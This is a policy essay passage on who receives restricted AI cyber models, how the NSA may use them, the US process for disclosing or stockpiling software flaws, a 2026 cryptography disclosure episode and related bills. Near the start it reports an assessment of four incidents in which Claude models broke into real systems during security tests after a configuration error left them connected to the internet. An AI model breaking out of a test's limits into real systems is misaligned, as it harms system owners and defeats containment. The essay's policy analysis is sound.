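Recipients do not all carry the same risk. A large bank may have hundreds of security staff, while the volunteers who maintain a piece of free software may have none. But the bank also has more employees who could lose a password, and more criminals try to steal one. Suppose that one of 40 recipients has a 20% risk and the other 39 have about 0.5% each, so that the average is still 1%. The chance of at least one compromise rises only from 33% to 35%, but half of the expected compromises now come from a single organisation. Removing that organisation, or fixing its security, would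 reduce the risk far more than shortening the list at random.

The risks are not independent either, because recipients share suppliers. In an extreme case, the only weakness of all 150 might be one shared supplier with a 1% chance of a breach each year. The chance of any compromise in a year would then be 1%, rather than the 78% for independent risks, but a breach would expose all 150 recipients at once. The expected number of compromised recipients would be 1.5 a year in both cases.

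Anthropic's testing shows how one supplier can cause several failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The incidents are a clear example of risks that were not independent, but they cannot be used to estimate *p* because they were failures to contain a model, not thefts of one.

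The calculation also counts only recipients. In April the weak point was a vendor, so a developer would have to include vendors in *n* to get a realistic answer. Counting organisations leaves out the number of people with access, which may matter more. One company that gives accounts to 500 employees could easily be a bigger risk than ten companies that give accounts to three each.

### What changes when the names are public

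Publishing the list does not change the recipients or their accounts, so the table above applies equally to a public list and a secret one. But publication could change the chance that an attacker succeeds against each recipient and the time it takes someone to notice.

Publishing the list would probably raise the chance of an attack, but more for some recipients than for others. Attackers already assume that big cloud companies and the NSA have the best models available, but they would be less likely to guess that a regional water company has them. Secrecy also protects less against a foreign intelligence service, which may have other ways to learn the names, than against ordinary criminals.

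Disclosing the recipients might speed up the detection of theft or unauthorised use. A researcher who saw a Mythos account for sale online would know whom to warn. Staff who learned that their organisation had access might recognise suspicious activity, and outsiders might question a recipient's ownership or security record. For a model on a classified network, outsiders would have almost nothing to observe, so naming the agency would probably do little to speed up detection.

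A second example, again with invented numbers, shows how faster detection could outweigh a higher risk of compromise. Suppose an unnamed recipient has a 1% chance of being compromised each year, and a compromise goes unnoticed for 100 days. The expected exposure is then one day a year. If naming the recipient raises the chance to 1.2% but cuts the time to detection to 60 days, the expected exposure falls by 28%, to 0.72 days a year.

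The result depends on the inputs. If naming the recipients raised the yearly risk to 1.2% but cut detection time only to 90 days, the exposure would be 1.08 days and secrecy would be slightly better. At that risk, the two policies would be equally good if detection took about 83 days. If detection took 60 days, naming would be better as long as the yearly risk stayed below about 1.7%.

Measuring harm in days also favours naming, because it assumes that a thief does the same damage every day. That is reasonable for an intruder like the April group, which kept using the model until somebody stopped it. It is wrong for a thief who copies a list of unrepaired flaws in the first hour, since finding the thief sooner does not recover the list. The comparison can allow for this by counting the immediate damage from each compromise as extra days of exposure. If secrecy carries a 1% chance of compromise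 and 100 days of exposure, and naming carries 1.2% and 60 days, naming is better only if the immediate damage is equivalent to fewer than 140 extra days. For stolen weights it would surely be equivalent to more, and secrecy would be the better choice wherever a name helped the thief.

Choosing between the policies would take real data on several points:

- how often attackers try to get into named and unnamed recipients, and how often they succeed;
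- how long each intrusion lasts before someone notices;
- who notices it, and whether that person knew the organisation was a recipient;
- what the intruder took, and how soon.

Researchers could best measure the effect of disclosure by following the same organisations before and after their names became public, alongside similar ones that stayed unnamed. Comparing April's named and unnamed recipients would mislead, because the named ones included Apple and Microsoft, which criminals attack constantly anyway. Anthropic's records and the recipients' security logs would provide much of the information. For classified deployments, only the agencies and their contractors would have the information.

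Even good records would miss intrusions that nobody has found yet. Anthropic found its first three testing incidents in July. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the configuration error until a review that month. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. This is modest evidence that preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover something an internal search has missed, although METR did not need a public list of recipients for that.

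Anthropic could find that incident seven months later only because it had kept the transcripts. By default it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days, so an investigator who discovered an intrusion after 100 days might have no record of how it began. Longer retention would help, but it would also create another store of sensitive findings that someone could steal. Faster automated monitoring would avoid that problem and could reduce the time to detection whether or not the recipients' names were public.

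## What happens to the flaws and methods that agencies find?

An agency that finds a zero-day with a restricted model can tell the software's maker, who can then fix the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy on or attack others who run the same software. It cannot do both for long, because the flaw stops being useful once it is fixed. While the agency keeps the flaw secret, hospitals and banks in its own country that use the software remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

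The NSA has lost control of secret flaws before. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools, some of which relied on flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a Columbia University article, concludes that the NSA probably did not violate the president's policy by keeping these flaws, because the policy had important loopholes. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world with the help of another leaked NSA tool. The agency had reportedly warned Microsoft after the leak, and Microsoft issued a patch two months before WannaCry, but many users had not installed it. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law journal article, cites both attacks as examples of what can go wrong when a government stockpiles flaws.

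### How the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works

The US government is supposed to decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The rules are in a charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The process has five steps:

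1. An agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It submits the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, normally within one business day. They have five business days to claim an interest and to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts meet and look for a compromise.
4. The Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, decides by consensus or, if that fails, by majority vote. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
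5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

The board's ten members are the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, but software makers have no seat.

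The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and asks whether the government has another way to get the same information. It also considers how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. It can choose a middle course, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

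Some flaws never reach the board. An agreement with a foreign government or a company can prevent disclosure, and a classified annex covers certain sensitive operations. The charter's definition of a vulnerability also excludes badly configured devices, although these may be just as useful to an intruder. A contract with an AI developer could in principle create an exemption by making the model's findings confidential. There is no public sign that Anthropic or OpenAI has agreed to such a term with any agency.

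The charter is executive branch policy, so the president can change it without Congress's approval. Congress has required only reports on how the process works. Each year ODNI must tell the intelligence committees, in secret, how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they excluded from review and how many the government disclosed. It must also publish the number disclosed and the number that makers then patched, as Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

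ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. Ten of them were flaws that the government had first considered in earlier years, so the yearly reconsideration does sometimes change the outcome. ODNI gave the number patched as "unknown". When Zetter wrote, ODNI had published no other year's figures, though it was supposed to have produced them back to 2018. The public figures don't include the number of flaws the government kept. The best outside estimate dates from 2016, when the researcher Jason Healey put the NSA's stock at only dozens, according to Fortune (2016).

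The charter appears to remain in force in its 2017 form. No replacement has been published, and the security company Rapid7 was still calling for updates to the charter in 2026. It is not publicly known whether the board has reviewed any flaw that an agency found with Mythos.

### Can the process cope with thousands of flaws?

By mid-2026 Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. An agency using the same model could easily find more flaws in a week than the board disclosed in all of 2023.

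The number of flaws alone need not overwhelm the board, because it mainly needs to discuss the ones that agencies disagree about. Suppose agencies submitted 1,000 confirmed flaws a year. Discussing each for ten minutes would take about 14 hours at every monthly meeting. If the agencies agreed at once to disclose nine in ten, the board would have about eight to discuss each month, a manageable number.

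Judging flaws one at a time is a bigger weakness, because Mythos can combine several small ones into a complete attack. The board might consider four minor flaws harmless individually and let an agency keep them all, without seeing that together they could be used to break into a server. Rapid7 has proposed adding information about such combinations to the public records of flaws, along with evidence that an AI has shown a flaw to be exploitable. Agencies could include the same information in their VEP submissions.

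The yearly review is also too slow. Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it, and models make it more likely that someone will. Suppose, for illustration, that others have a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw each month, or about 11% over a year. If better models raised the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance would be about 72%. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If only Mythos could find a flaw in January, anyone with a downloaded model might be able to find it before the board's next review.

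An agency might also never check everything its model reports. The charter applies to flaws the government knows about, and an unconfirmed report from a model may not count. Thousands of reports could therefore remain on an agency's server without reaching the software makers or the board, and a thief who copied them could check them.

Disclosure helps only if the maker can act on it. Only 126 of the Glasswing findings had led to published entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. That count understates the repairs, since some findings do not merit an entry and makers often wait for a patch before publishing one. Still, makers were under strain. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a 30 July forum on flaws found by AI, and the rising volume of reports was one of their main concerns, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). If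 an agency sent a small software team 500 reports in one day, the team could take longer to repair the three flaws that mattered.

Few AI-found flaws are known to have been used in attacks. The security firm VulnCheck confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%) in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for flaws in general. An agency could therefore disclose most of what a model finds without losing much of its ability to spy. But the figure covers only publicly catalogued flaws and attacks that somebody noticed, so it does not measure how often agencies use the flaws they keep.

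### The report of offensive use

The most direct evidence that the NSA uses Mythos in offensive cyber operations is an early June Financial Times report based on anonymous sources. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) was among the articles that repeated it. According to TechRepublic, the Anthropic engineers placed at the agency were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications for them.

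The published accounts do not establish what "offensive cyber operations" means here. The NSA might use the model to search for flaws, write tools that exploit them, plan an operation or break into a live network. The engineers' presence does not show which, because a customer may need much the same help to set up a model for defence.

No official has publicly confirmed or denied the offensive work, but NSA officials have been more willing to discuss routine uses. In September David Imbordino, who runs the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said it was looking at how AI could help analysts sort through far more data, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. That directorate works on both intelligence collection and defence, so even a named official's account of its tools would not reveal what it does with a flaw.

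The NSA's reported trial of Mythos on Microsoft's systems is the work most relevant to whether agencies have flaws fixed or keep them secret. If the NSA found new flaws, the charter required it to submit them unless an exemption applied. It is not publicly known whether the NSA submitted any or whether Microsoft heard about them.

### The test on the NSA's own systems

Reports differ on which classified systems Senator Warner said Mythos broke into within hours. In Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, which credits The Economist, the model was Mythos 5 and it broke into almost all of the NSA's own systems. DiMolfetta reported Warner as saying that it broke into almost all of the government's classified systems, which would be a much larger set.

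It is also unclear which model the NSA tested. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 three days after releasing it, so if the NSA tested that model, it either did so in those three days or had access before the release. The testers may instead have used Mythos Preview, since the version could easily have been misstated as the account passed from General Rudd to Warner.

Chomsky's unnamed sources called the work controlled testing, which fits the US official's description of red-teaming. Neither the NSA nor Rudd is known to have publicly confirmed the result. A red team may start with an ordinary employee's account or with knowledge of the network that an outsider would lack, and the network's defenders may have orders not to interfere. Unless the test conditions are known, "within hours" is a reason to take the model seriously but does not show how quickly a foreign spy could have done the same.

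There is little evidence that these tests caused the June export controls, though they may have made officials more anxious. Chomsky presents the controls as a response to the danger the tests revealed, but Sacks gave a different reason at the time.

The NSA had strong reason to repair its own networks afterwards. Some of the weaknesses were probably mistakes in how the agency had set up its machines, which affect nobody else. But its networks also run a good deal of commercial software, so others may have been flaws in products that banks and foreign governments use too. The agency could protect itself from some of those flaws by changing a setting or blocking a connection, and would then have less reason to press the maker to fix them quickly.

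### Who loses when nobody knows the agency is looking?

A software maker that knew an agency was searching its product for flaws could ask what the agency had found, offer a secure way to report it, and set aside staff for repairs. When the recipient is undisclosed, the maker does not know whom to ask. If it knew, the agency might still refuse to answer, but the maker could at least distinguish a refusal from a reply that the agency had found nothing.

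Other defenders lose time when they unknowingly repeat an agency's search. If CISA and a bank both spend a week searching the same open-source program, one of them could have searched a different program. GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse, is supposed to prevent this duplication among participating organisations, but it can do so only if agencies tell it what they are examining. An intelligence service that wants to keep a flaw secret has good reason to withhold that information. Defenders may also wrongly assume that a government with such a capable model has already checked widely used software.

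Foreign governments may misinterpret an agency's tests of live systems. These tests send traffic that a system's owner may detect, whereas outsiders don't notice when an agency examines source code on its own isolated computers. A foreign ministry that found an American agency probing a server could hardly tell whether the agency was looking for exposed machines to warn about or preparing an attack. Knowing that the agency had Mythos would not reassure the ministry. It would need to know why the agency was probing the server, and an agency that both spies and defends would struggle to prove its purpose.

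Secrecy can also help defence. An agency that protects its most sensitive networks before a patch comes out does not have to race attackers who study the patch. A few weeks' delay to do this may be justified. The public also benefits when the agency then reports the flaw. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and let Microsoft credit it publicly. Windows users got the patch without needing to know how the NSA had found the flaw. This benefit depends on prompt reporting, but an agency has less to lose by waiting once its own machines are safe.

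### The cryptography case of December 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the same choice came up over widely used encryption methods, which are much harder to repair than a program. Most secure websites rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which are safe only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve those problems, so governments had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different ones. Replacing the old methods everywhere takes years, and it cannot protect messages that a spy has already copied and stored. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

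Anthropic had published earlier cryptographic results openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was still choosing its new cryptographic methods.

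The companies kept later findings secret. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations had been going on since the summer.

On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. On 8 December the NSA pushed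 back against these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Officials probably made a request, since two news organisations reported one, but its text is not public. If they asked the company to limit the work to a few trusted researchers, its staff could have seen that as a pause, while the NSA saw it as ordinary coordination.

#### A week of warnings

The government had made part of the matter public on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate advisory the same day, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Many readers were confused, but the two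 statements are compatible if the danger is serious and still some way off.

Nobody officially named the affected methods. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks in its guidance to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from such clues that the secret finding might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

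Soghoian (2026) collected these remarks in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and argued that the silence was itself doing harm. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had published one short statement that named no algorithm. As Soghoian understood it, experts who knew more had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. Soghoian feared that replacing the old methods in a rush would cost more than a planned replacement and could knock important systems offline. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged amid the alarm, and one US official said that "people don't need to hoard food", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

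In their own statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks, and planned to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027.

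They announced no pause. They defended testing models for these abilities, arguing that it gives defenders time to act, and cited the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. This reads like a polite refusal of any request to stop altogether, though it is consistent with their having moved the work to a smaller team.

#### Did the NSA already know?

Soghoian asks whether the NSA had found the weaknesses years earlier and kept them for its own use. Only people with access to classified information could answer. The agency employs many mathematicians and closely guards its codebreaking successes, but neither fact is evidence that it had found these weaknesses.

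Soghoian also thinks the VEP probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter requires an agency that finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the VEP. But the charter covers flaws in "information systems and technologies", and one could argue that a mathematical shortcut is neither. Even if the charter does cover such shortcuts, the NSA would be responsible for submitting them, and it would have the most to gain from keeping them secret.

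In this case, two companies already knew about the discovery, so the NSA could ask them to be discreet but could not suppress it. The agency also urged the owners of sensitive systems to replace the old methods. If its own analysts had made the same discovery with a restricted model on a classified network, no one outside government, including the developer, would have had to know.

#### Careful disclosure or slower research?

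On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, set out the main case against a pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer cooperation between the companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She accepts that researchers should handle dangerous findings carefully, especially when users need time to protect themselves, but argues that being careful about publishing a discovery is different from not making it. People trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument does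 not depend on it.

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials worried instead that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress of its own. A pause makes sense if rivals are most likely to get the methods by theft, since there would be less to steal. If rivals would soon find the methods themselves, a pause mostly delays defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic reached their findings separately, which supports Goldwasser's view, although both have far more computing power than most of their competitors.

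A full pause would also have stopped researchers from testing the replacements. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack related to the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged it impractical, which is useful to know before the internet depends on those standards. The small team that the NSA reportedly wanted could have continued such tests, but outside cryptographers could not have checked its results unless the companies and the agency released them.

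## Should the recipients be named?

Hardly anyone wants agencies to publish the flaws they use a restricted model to find before someone has repaired them. Whether to name the organisations that use the model is harder to decide. Publishing a name is far less dangerous than publishing an unrepaired flaw, but the public also learns less from a name than people on both sides tend to assume.

### The case for secrecy

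Attackers would learn from a published list whose accounts and information about unrepaired flaws to try to steal. The White House cyber office presumably had a similar concern in October, when it withheld the documents that identify trusted partners.

The argument that naming recipients exposes them to attack is much stronger for a small utility than for the NSA or Microsoft, which are already obvious targets. Faster detection can also outweigh a small rise in attacks. Anthropic's practice is only partly consistent with this reasoning, since it named Apple and Microsoft when it launched Project Glasswing but reportedly left out the NSA.

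Secrecy about an intelligence agency's access is also meant to hide what the agency can do. A foreign ministry that learns a hostile agency has Mythos can replace its oldest software and watch its servers more closely. The NSA made a similar argument in the 2012 case about its contacts with Google, saying that confirming any contact could reveal which attacks it considered a threat to government systems.

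But foreign governments can guess that the NSA has the best American models, and since Senator Warner's remarks in June they have had little need to guess. They would learn little from an official statement that the agency uses Mythos, and much more from the version, the date the agency received it, and whether it runs on a classified network. The argument therefore supports withholding those details more than withholding the agency's name, except perhaps for a small agency that nobody suspects of having the model.

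Officials also worry that publicity would deter cooperation. In the Google case, the NSA said companies might hesitate to approach it if a records request could expose them. An AI developer has similar reasons for caution, because foreign customers may leave a company that openly equips American spies, and some of its staff may object.

Publicity does not seem to have deterred developers from cooperating on testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all signed agreements with CAISI that the government then announced, and British testers have worked openly with several developers. Espionage could well be different, since a company may be embarrassed to be known as a supplier to an intelligence agency, even if it is proud to work with testers. But if customers would leave on learning of such a relationship, they have an interest in knowing about it, and the developer's wish to keep them is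 a commercial reason for secrecy rather than a security one.

### The case for naming

The best argument for publishing names is that it can help expose favouritism. In August, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that roughly 100 organisations had approved access, and noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She called this "an industrial policy without accountability" and argued that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate access. If officials turn down a bank, it cannot show that they treated its rival better unless it knows that the rival was approved.

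*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, compares the secret process with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The comparison fits the review of models better than the choice of recipients, because a drug regulator doesn't normally decide which hospitals get a new drug first.

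Defenders of secrecy can rightly say that an honest reader could catch favouritism without the list being made public, but that reader has to be independent of the people who chose the recipients. At present, the only people known to have the government's lists are officials and the developers who depend on those officials' goodwill.

Naming the recipients does less to expose misuse, because a name does not show whether an agency like the NSA is using the model for defence or for espionage. It mainly gives legislators, journalists and inspectors a reason to ask. This is useful because few people ask an agency about a tool they do not know it has, but it does not tell them what the agency did.

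A public list would also show gaps in defence. Reporters found out in April that CISA did not have Mythos Preview, and CISA got it about two months later. Nobody has shown that the news stories sped this up, but they made the omission hard to ignore. Attackers could read the gaps too, but they can already assume that almost any particular hospital lacks the model, because the United States has thousands of hospitals and water utilities and Anthropic had about 200 recipients by June.

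### What happened to the recipients that are public?

Some recipients have been publicly known for most of the year, which gives a little evidence about the danger of naming them. The UK's AI Security Institute has published its results on Mythos since April, and Anthropic named its eleven outside launch partners that month. No public report links a theft, an intrusion or a leaked flaw at any of them to the publication of its name. The April intruders used the access of a contractor that was apparently not a Glasswing recipient. The institute's serious incident in July came from how it had set up a test.

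This is weak evidence of safety. Eight months is a short time, victims often stay silent, and a company that criminals attack every day cannot tell which attackers had read a list. The named companies are also among those best able to defend themselves, so we can infer very little from their experience about what would happen to a rural hospital if it were named.

SK Telecom did suffer for being known as a member. It was an easy suspect in June, when anonymous officials described a South Korean recipient with suspected ties to China. But suspicion spread to all three of the country's big operators because the officials would not name the company.

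Being publicly known as a tester may have protected the British institute. When Anthropic left it out of testing Mythos 5.1, people noticed because the institute had openly tested earlier models, and within weeks the Trump administration had reportedly dropped its request that the institute wait. An unnamed tester could have lost its access without anyone outside finding out. But the institute publishes much of its work, so its experience is a good guide for CAISI but not for the NSA.

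### From a secret register to a public list

Between complete secrecy and full publication there are several arrangements, and they differ in what they would catch.

The most limited form of disclosure would be a confidential register. Developers and agencies would report each recipient to an overseer, along with the model version, whether the recipient was testing or using the model, where it ran and who approved it. Only a few people with security clearances would see the entries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could keep the register. It would be more independent than an inspector general because it works for Congress, while the president can dismiss inspectors general.

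The main danger is theft of the register, since one break-in would expose every name. Keeping it on an isolated computer would reduce that risk but not remove it. But the register would let the overseer spot an unsuitable recipient early, whereas officials reportedly learned of the South Korean company only after it had access. The overseer could also see whether approvals followed political loyalty, though this would achieve little unless the overseer had to report any pattern to someone with the power to act.

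Much of the information for a register seems to exist already. In October, the White House cyber office withheld 28 messages about trusted partners, which must contain many of the names. Someone who had no part in choosing the partners still needs to see those names.

Notifying congressional committees would involve elected politicians from both parties. A law could require an agency to tell the committees that oversee it when it receives a restricted model, for example within 30 days, and to explain why it wanted the model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly give access to one party's national committee and not the other's. If the notice also covered private partners, members of the excluded party would see who had access. They usually could not publish the list, but they could hold up a budget or a nomination, which gives them much more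 power than an auditor has.

The remaining risk is a leak, which grows with the number of members and staff who know. It is also unclear which committee to tell. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, others oversee CISA, and a private trusted partner has no obvious committee. The list could be split among several committees, so that none of them saw all of it.

Publishing counts would be the first step that gave the public any information. The government might report that a model had gone to 3 intelligence agencies, 9 civilian agencies, 40 power companies and no community banks. Readers would see that community banks had not received the model, even though the June executive order singles them out for help. They could not tell whether the 40 power companies belonged to the president's friends. Broad categories would give an attacker little help, but a narrow one such as "one signals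 intelligence agency" could identify the recipient, because there is only one plausible candidate.

Publishing names after a delay would let outsiders check each choice of recipient. A year might be long enough, because open models have trailed closed ones by well under a year on cyber tasks. By then many attackers would have similar tools, so knowing that an agency once had Mythos Preview would reveal little about any special ability. But an organisation that had the old model probably has its successor, so attackers could still use the list to identify current users. A recipient's name should stay secret for longer if its security flaws remain unrepaired.

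Delay also weakens the remedy. If officials gave one party a better model before an election, publishing the names a year later would be too late to inform voters in that election. Still, an official who knows the names will be published has a reason to choose recipients who can be defended. An agency could request a longer delay, provided someone outside the agency had to approve it.

Publishing all the names immediately would let everybody see them while there is still time to object. It would expose favouritism soonest and let software makers ask the right agencies about flaws. It would also carry the most risk, especially for small recipients with poor security and for agencies whose possession of a model is a real secret. The public still would not learn what an agency did with the model unless the agency also had to publish its purposes.

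There is no good reason to apply one rule to all recipients. Governments could name testers immediately, as Britain already does, and name civilian agencies soon after they get access. They could wait to name small utilities and hospitals until those had fixed the flaws the model found. For an intelligence agency, recording its access in a register and notifying Congress would expose more problems than naming it publicly, because overseers with security clearance could ask what the agency was doing.

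### What surveillance statistics have and have not revealed

The United States already publishes figures on activities at least as secret as these. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has issued yearly surveillance statistics since 2014, and a 2015 law made many of them compulsory. They include figures for section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. The number of targets under section 702 rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024.

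These totals have sometimes mattered. The 2022 edition showed that the FBI had searched section 702 data for information about Americans up to 3.4 million times in the year to November 2021. Almost 2 million of those searches came from an effort to find the victims of foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure. After the FBI tightened its procedures, the yearly total fell by about 96%, measured by a revised counting method.

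But the statistics have never shown who the targets were, which companies supplied the data, how many Americans' messages the agencies hold or which searches were improper. The public learned about one of the worst improper searches from a surveillance court opinion released in 2023. An FBI analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search. The totals gave people a reason to ask questions, but answering them required access to the records.

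Publishing the number of recipients would work less well than publishing the number of searches, because the numbers are far smaller. A total of 292,000 targets does not reveal any one of them. The US intelligence community has only 18 members, so a rise from two recipients to three could reveal a good deal. American technology companies face a similar problem with national security orders, and the law lets them report these in broad bands, such as 0 to 499.

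More useful figures might be how many flaws agencies found with restricted models, how many they reported to software makers, and how many they kept secret. Publishing them would not require naming anyone, and would show whether an agency with a powerful model had stopped reporting what it found.

### The bills before Congress

None of the main proposals would require recipients to be named publicly. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It was referred to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further progress as of September.

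The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deployed the model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic risks, but not its recipients. A developer that supplied a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, could send the report to the Commerce Department and postpone publication until it first deployed the model without such obligations. The report on a model that went only to the NSA might therefore never be published.

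The bill's auditing rules are the closest it comes to a confidential register. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it the unredacted records it reasonably needed, which could include a list of recipients. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the verifier would have little reason to ask about an agency's use of a model. The bill also exempts the verifier's reports to the Commerce Department from the Freedom of Information Act.

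Under the bill, Congress would get prompt notice only of emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including by barring particular people or groups from access. The Secretary would have to send the order to the commerce and judiciary committees within three days. The bill would not require notice when an agency received a model or when officials approved a partner. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights within 72 hours, but this rule would probably not have covered April's breach involving Mythos Preview, because the intruders are not known to have accessed the model's weights.

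The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose how they deploy models, where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. That could block a state law requiring a list of recipients.

The FRONTIER Act is part of a broader framework, according to Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That framework is the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which its sponsors circulated as a discussion draft dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order. De Mooy describes the draft's methods as transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing. None of these necessarily reveals who has a model, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers or the government to disclose it.

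The AI Kill Switch Act deals with stopping a model rather than who has it. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security could step in when a model did something risky that its developer had not intended. In October the idea was still a proposal, and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that it remained unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when.

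The bill could still affect recipients indirectly, because a developer can shut down every copy of a model only if it knows where they all are. Anthropic told a court that it cannot shut down the models it delivers to the Defense Department, so a shutdown duty that covered classified networks would change that relationship. Lawmakers may prefer to exempt those networks.

De Mooy also mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Under the bill as she describes it, Congress would learn of a recipient only after a serious incident there, and only if the report named the recipient. The bill is not known to have passed either chamber.

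### What outside experts recommend

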